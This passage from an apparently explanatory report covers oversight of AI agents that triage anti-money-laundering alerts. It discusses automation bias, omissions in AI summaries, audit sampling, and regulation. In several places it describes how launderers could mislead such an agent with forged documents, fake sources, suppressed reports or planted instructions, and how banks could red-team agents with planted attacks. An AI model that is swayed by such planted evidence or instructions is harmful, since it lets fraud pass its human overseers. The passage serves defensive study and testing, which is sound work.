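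In one experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted an AI's suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong. Experience only partly protects against following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a test in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. Reviewers would come to trust an investigative agent in the same way, because most alerts are innocent and the agent would usually be right to close them.

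Reviewers may also stop checking carefully. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people checking facts made less effort when the AI was confident, although they gave its predictions too little weight overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra work.

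Other results are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that automation bias was weak or absent in seven studies where experts did tasks similar to their usual work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who reviewed court cases with an AI's help caught most of the AI's mistakes.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts sort alerts about possible hacking. The analysts overruled the assistant outright in seven cases, closing each as harmless after it had called the activity malicious. This shows they didn't accept its answers blindly, but it doesn't show that they would notice an attack the assistant had wrongly cleared.

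In *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Bagashvili (2025) tested 52 AML employees at a Georgian bank on tasks such as tracing a company's owners, and compared their time, accuracy, satisfaction and confidence with and without AI. These measures show whether the tool helps with ordinary work, but not whether staff notice when someone has manipulated it.

### What a summary leaves out

Suppose the agent reports that the furniture importer's forty payments were deposits on sofas, but leaves out the clause that lets the buyer redirect payments to a third company. Every sentence in the summary may still match a record. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out that an omitted fact, unlike an invented one, leaves no text to verify. Even a careful reviewer can't find the clause by reading only the summary.

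AI summaries can leave facts out more often than they make them up. *OmitEHR* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians checked 147 AI summaries of medical records and flagged 46 omissions and 5 unsupported statements.

A second model doesn't reliably solve the problem, even if it has the original. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had models check medical notes against consultation transcripts. They measured how often a model scored a flawed note below an otherwise identical correct one, so guessing would give 50 percent. Depending on the checker's design, models did this 79 to 94 percent of the time when facts had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when facts were missing.

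Fox and colleagues think that asking a model "is anything missing?" gives it nothing definite to check. Listing the facts in the transcript and looking for each one in the note worked better, but the more sensitive of their two methods still found only 37 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the correct ones. A bank can do better with its ledger, because ordinary code can list every large payment and counterparty and check that the summary mentions each one.

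Records of the work also help reviewers detect flaws. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) asked language models to detect flaws in research done by AI agents. The models were right 51 percent of the time, about chance, when they had only the finished paper, and 74 percent of the time when they had the agents' logs and code.

### Opening the original records

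Having a reviewer open the original records, or see what the agent searched for and didn't find, is a different safeguard from having one approve a summary. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured part of this difference. They asked people recruited online to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate, and varied how much of a second AI's fact-check the participants saw. The results below cover the sentences on which the second AI was least confident.

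When the AI's verdict was correct, people who saw only its search results and word-for-word quotes were right 79 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent without help, a difference small enough to be chance. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was correct, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

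In a later round, when participants had more experience, quotes and search results no longer helped, and seeing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Experienced investigators might therefore do better if they see the agent's verdict last. *Trusting the Tool* notes that people rely less on an AI if they must decide before seeing its recommendation. An investigator could look at the ledger and write down a provisional view before opening the summary.

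Different kinds of review can catch different attacks:

| What the reviewer examines | What they can catch | What can still get past them |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | Contradictions and implausible claims | Anything the agent left out |
| The records it cites | Misquoted documents and text hidden from human readers, if the extracted text is shown too | Records it never cited |
| The full list of records and searches | Skipped files, failed pages and faulty queries | A consistent set of false documents |
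| Records from a carrier, court or other outside party | Documents that conflict with those records | Lies that no outside record contradicts |

A reviewer who approves 80 closures in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each, which is enough to read a summary but rarely enough to call a shipping company. A bank can speed up some checks by improving what the agent gives reviewers, and do the slowest checks on only a sample of cases.

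### An AML framework that tests its explanations

An AI investigator can give a convincing explanation for a wrong decision. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) had an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B investigate 60 uncertain cases from a synthetic payments dataset. The agent was right in 39 cases, while a simple cutoff on the fraud score it had been given was right in 43. It disagreed with the cutoff in eight cases and was wrong in six, often with a coherent explanation. In one case, it noted that money from nine senders looked suspicious, then cleared the payment because its numbers were closer to those of a known legitimate payment than to those of a known fraud.

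Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, published a framework in April that tests whether an explanation matches the decision. It works in four steps:

1. The software retrieves policies, customer details, transactions and similar old cases, and gives each item an identifier.
2. The model recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert. Every paragraph of its explanation must cite at least one item, and it must separate supporting evidence from contradicting or missing evidence.
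3. A verifier checks that the cited items exist and that amounts and dates match them. If they don't, the model has to correct its answer.
4. The software makes small changes to the facts, such as removing a suspicious link between accounts, and runs the case again. If that link was supposedly decisive, the recommendation should change. It also removes a cited item to see whether the model stops relying on it.

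The results on synthetic data were:

| System | Escalations that were right | Suspicious alerts escalated | Citations to items that exist | Sentences their citations support | Sensible response when evidence was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 18% | 78% | – | – | – |
| Graph neural network | 46% | 71% | – | – | – |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 62% | 54% | 39% |
| With retrieval and citations | 49% | 73% | 96% | 83% | 57% |
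| Full framework | 53% | 75% | 98% | 88% | 76% |

The full framework still missed a quarter of the suspicious alerts, slightly more than the fixed rules did, but it raised far fewer false alarms. Its 98 percent citation score shows only that the cited items existed, so a forged contract in the file would count as a valid citation.

Torres and colleagues didn't build the framework to withstand an adversary. One of their tests included mildly conflicting or incomplete evidence, but nobody tried to mislead the system. They acknowledge the risk of prompt injection and recommend other protections against it.

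The removal test could still help against fabricated evidence. If the importer's alert goes from "dismiss" to "escalate" when the software removes the buyer's website, the reviewer knows to check the website first. But if a launderer supplies a website, an article and an invoice, removing any one of them may not change the result. Scoring the case without anything the customer could have written avoids this problem by removing all three at once.

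### How many closed cases to audit

A bank can't fully re-investigate every alert, but it can do so for a random sample. Economists call this kind of problem an inspection game, in which the inspector chooses how often to check and the other side chooses whether to cheat.

Suppose that, before releasing any money, the bank audits a share *q* of the alerts that the agent wants to close. An audit exposes an attack with probability *d*. The launderer gains *G* if the attack succeeds and loses *L* if the bank catches it, which happens with probability *qd*. If the attack always fools the agent, the launderer's expected profit is (1 − *qd*)*G* − *qdL*. An attack is therefore unprofitable when *q* is greater than *G* ÷ (*d*(*G* + *L*)).

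If a launderer gains $50,000 from an undetected attack and loses $200,000 from an exposed one, and audits expose 80 percent of the attacks they examine, the bank has to audit more than 25 percent of closures to make attacks unprofitable on average. At 20 percent, the launderer can expect to make $10,000 per attack, and at 30 percent to lose $10,000.

The next table uses invented numbers. It keeps the gain at $50,000 and varies the loss. It assumes that the thorough audit exposes 80 percent of attacks, while a reviewer who rereads the summary exposes 10 percent.

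| Launderer | Loss if caught | Thorough audits needed | Summary reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established company with assets to lose | $950,000 | More than 6.25% | More than 50% |
| Small company with a real owner | $200,000 | More than 25% | Impossible |
| Disposable company with a hired director | $2,000 | Impossible | Impossible |

The bank couldn't deter the small company even by reviewing every summary, because these reviews rarely expose anything. The disposable company is even harder to deter, because its owner loses only the price of a replacement and would still profit under thorough audits of every closure.

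To deter such fraudsters, the bank has to raise their losses or reduce their gains. Suppose a ring runs 30 companies, each with $10,000 in its account and a replacement cost of $2,000. If catching one company lets the bank find and freeze all 30, the ring loses $360,000, and thorough audits of just over 15 percent of closures are enough to deter it. This depends on the bank finding what the companies have in common, such as a director, device or phone number.

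If the audit comes after the money has left, the launderer keeps the $50,000 even when caught. The bank then needs *qdL* to exceed *G*, which is impossible when a fraudster has only $2,000 to lose.

The sample must include cases the agent closed with high confidence, because those are what a good attack produces. A computer should draw the sample, so that neither the agent nor an employee can steer cases away from it. The bank also has to keep auditing when it finds nothing. Audits that deter attacks will look like a waste of money, but attacks will become profitable again once the audits stop.

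Audits also measure how often the agent wrongly closes alerts. If thorough audits of 500 random closures find five launderers and miss a fifth of those present, the true rate is about 1.25 percent. At that rate, a bank that closes 100,000 alerts a year would wrongly close about 1,250 of them.

### Reopening cases when a source turns out to be false

Some lies are discovered only later, perhaps when police find that the trade magazine praising the importer's buyer was a fake. The bank must then find the other cases that relied on the magazine, which it can do quickly if it has kept a copy of every source and a list of the cases that used it. Torres and colleagues suggest logging the retrieved evidence, the model's output and the results of the checks for every case, which would provide most of these records.

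The removal test can then reduce the work. Suppose 400 closed cases used the magazine. The bank reruns each case several times without it, because the model's answers vary, and finds that the recommendation changes in 35. Investigators start with those 35 and any other cases where the money is still in the account. They should also check cases that relied on other sites with the same owner.

Rerunning cases this way doesn't help with suppression, because the missing report was never in the file. To look for suppressed reports, the bank can repeat its searches on closed cases a few months later. Google restored many of the articles in the Investigate Europe campaign, so a second search might find what the first one missed.

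The bank should also reopen cases where the false source counted against a customer. It may have closed an innocent person's account or filed a report that it now needs to correct. In both kinds of case, it must also correct the stored notes and training labels.

### How to test an agent

A useful test has the agent carry out a whole investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tests agents this way on hacking alerts. Each agent receives one alert and must search for evidence in a working security database, which the researchers filled with recorded activity from known attacks. A bank could do the same with old alerts whose outcome it knows.

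The testers then plant attacks in copies of these cases. If they run each case with and without the attack, and repeat the clean version several times, they can separate the attack's effect from random variation. The attacks should include false documents and missing reports as well as planted instructions, and the attackers should have a copy of the agent so they can see the results and adapt.

Missing evidence is hard to simulate. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, 44 percent of their attempts failed a later check, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A tester who hides a conviction from an AI investigator must likewise check that no old case file mentions it.

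The bank also needs a strict rule for what counts as a warning. Breitinger and colleagues count an attack as successful unless the model's warning is specific enough to direct the examiner to the error. By that standard, "the carrier has no record of this container" would count as a warning, but "some information could not be verified" would be too vague.

Audits need to score wrongly cleared and wrongly accused customers separately, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which error an agent makes. If 50 of 1,000 alerts concern launderers, an agent that closes every alert is 95 percent accurate. An agent that catches 40 of the launderers and wrongly escalates 95 honest customers is far more useful, but only 89.5 percent accurate. Accuracy also hides the pattern in Sharma's results, where all eight of the agent's disagreements with the cutoff were verdicts of "not fraud". As a result,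 the agent cleared six more frauds than the cutoff did and accused two fewer innocent customers.

The investigators need testing too. The bank can plant test cases in their normal queue and count how many they catch, which gives a measured value for *d* in the audit calculation. It has to mark these cases in a way the investigators can't see, so that nobody files a real report about an invented customer. The bank should repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

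### What supervisors had asked for by late 2026

No supervisor in the United States, the European Union, Britain or Singapore appears to have set a minimum audit rate or a maximum success rate for attacks on these agents.

The new US guidance on model risk doesn't cover AI agents. It contains no enforceable standards even for the models it does cover, and the OCC says it won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors can still object when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, and they plan to ask for information about AI models, including agents. Under a footnote in the guidance, quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, each bank decides through its own risk management how to control the tools the guidance doesn't cover.

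Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as quoted in *EU AI Act automation bias* (2026), says that people who oversee a high-risk system should remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. This may not apply to an investigative agent, because the Act exempts fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring. Awareness also does little to help a reviewer who sees only the agent's summary.

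Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published the Mills Review of AI in retail finance in July 2026. Deloitte expects no AI-specific rules soon (*The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*). Firms must apply their existing duties to increasingly autonomous systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026), and the FCA promised examples of good and poor practice later in the year.

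The Mills Review is more specific about oversight than the American guidance. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says firms need to decide whether a person approves each action, supervises the work or reviews only exceptions. Freshfields (2026) adds that firms will need clear permissions, auditable records and ways to escalate problems. It also says the review favours monitoring AI in use over checking it once before launch.

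Singapore has gone furthest. On October 7, 2026, its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on AI risk that apply to all financial institutions and cover AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. They take effect a year later. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) describes the draft, which covered oversight, risk management, controls throughout a system's life, and the staff and skills needed to use AI. In July, MAS and a group of financial firms had published a white paper proposing safeguards for agents while they run.
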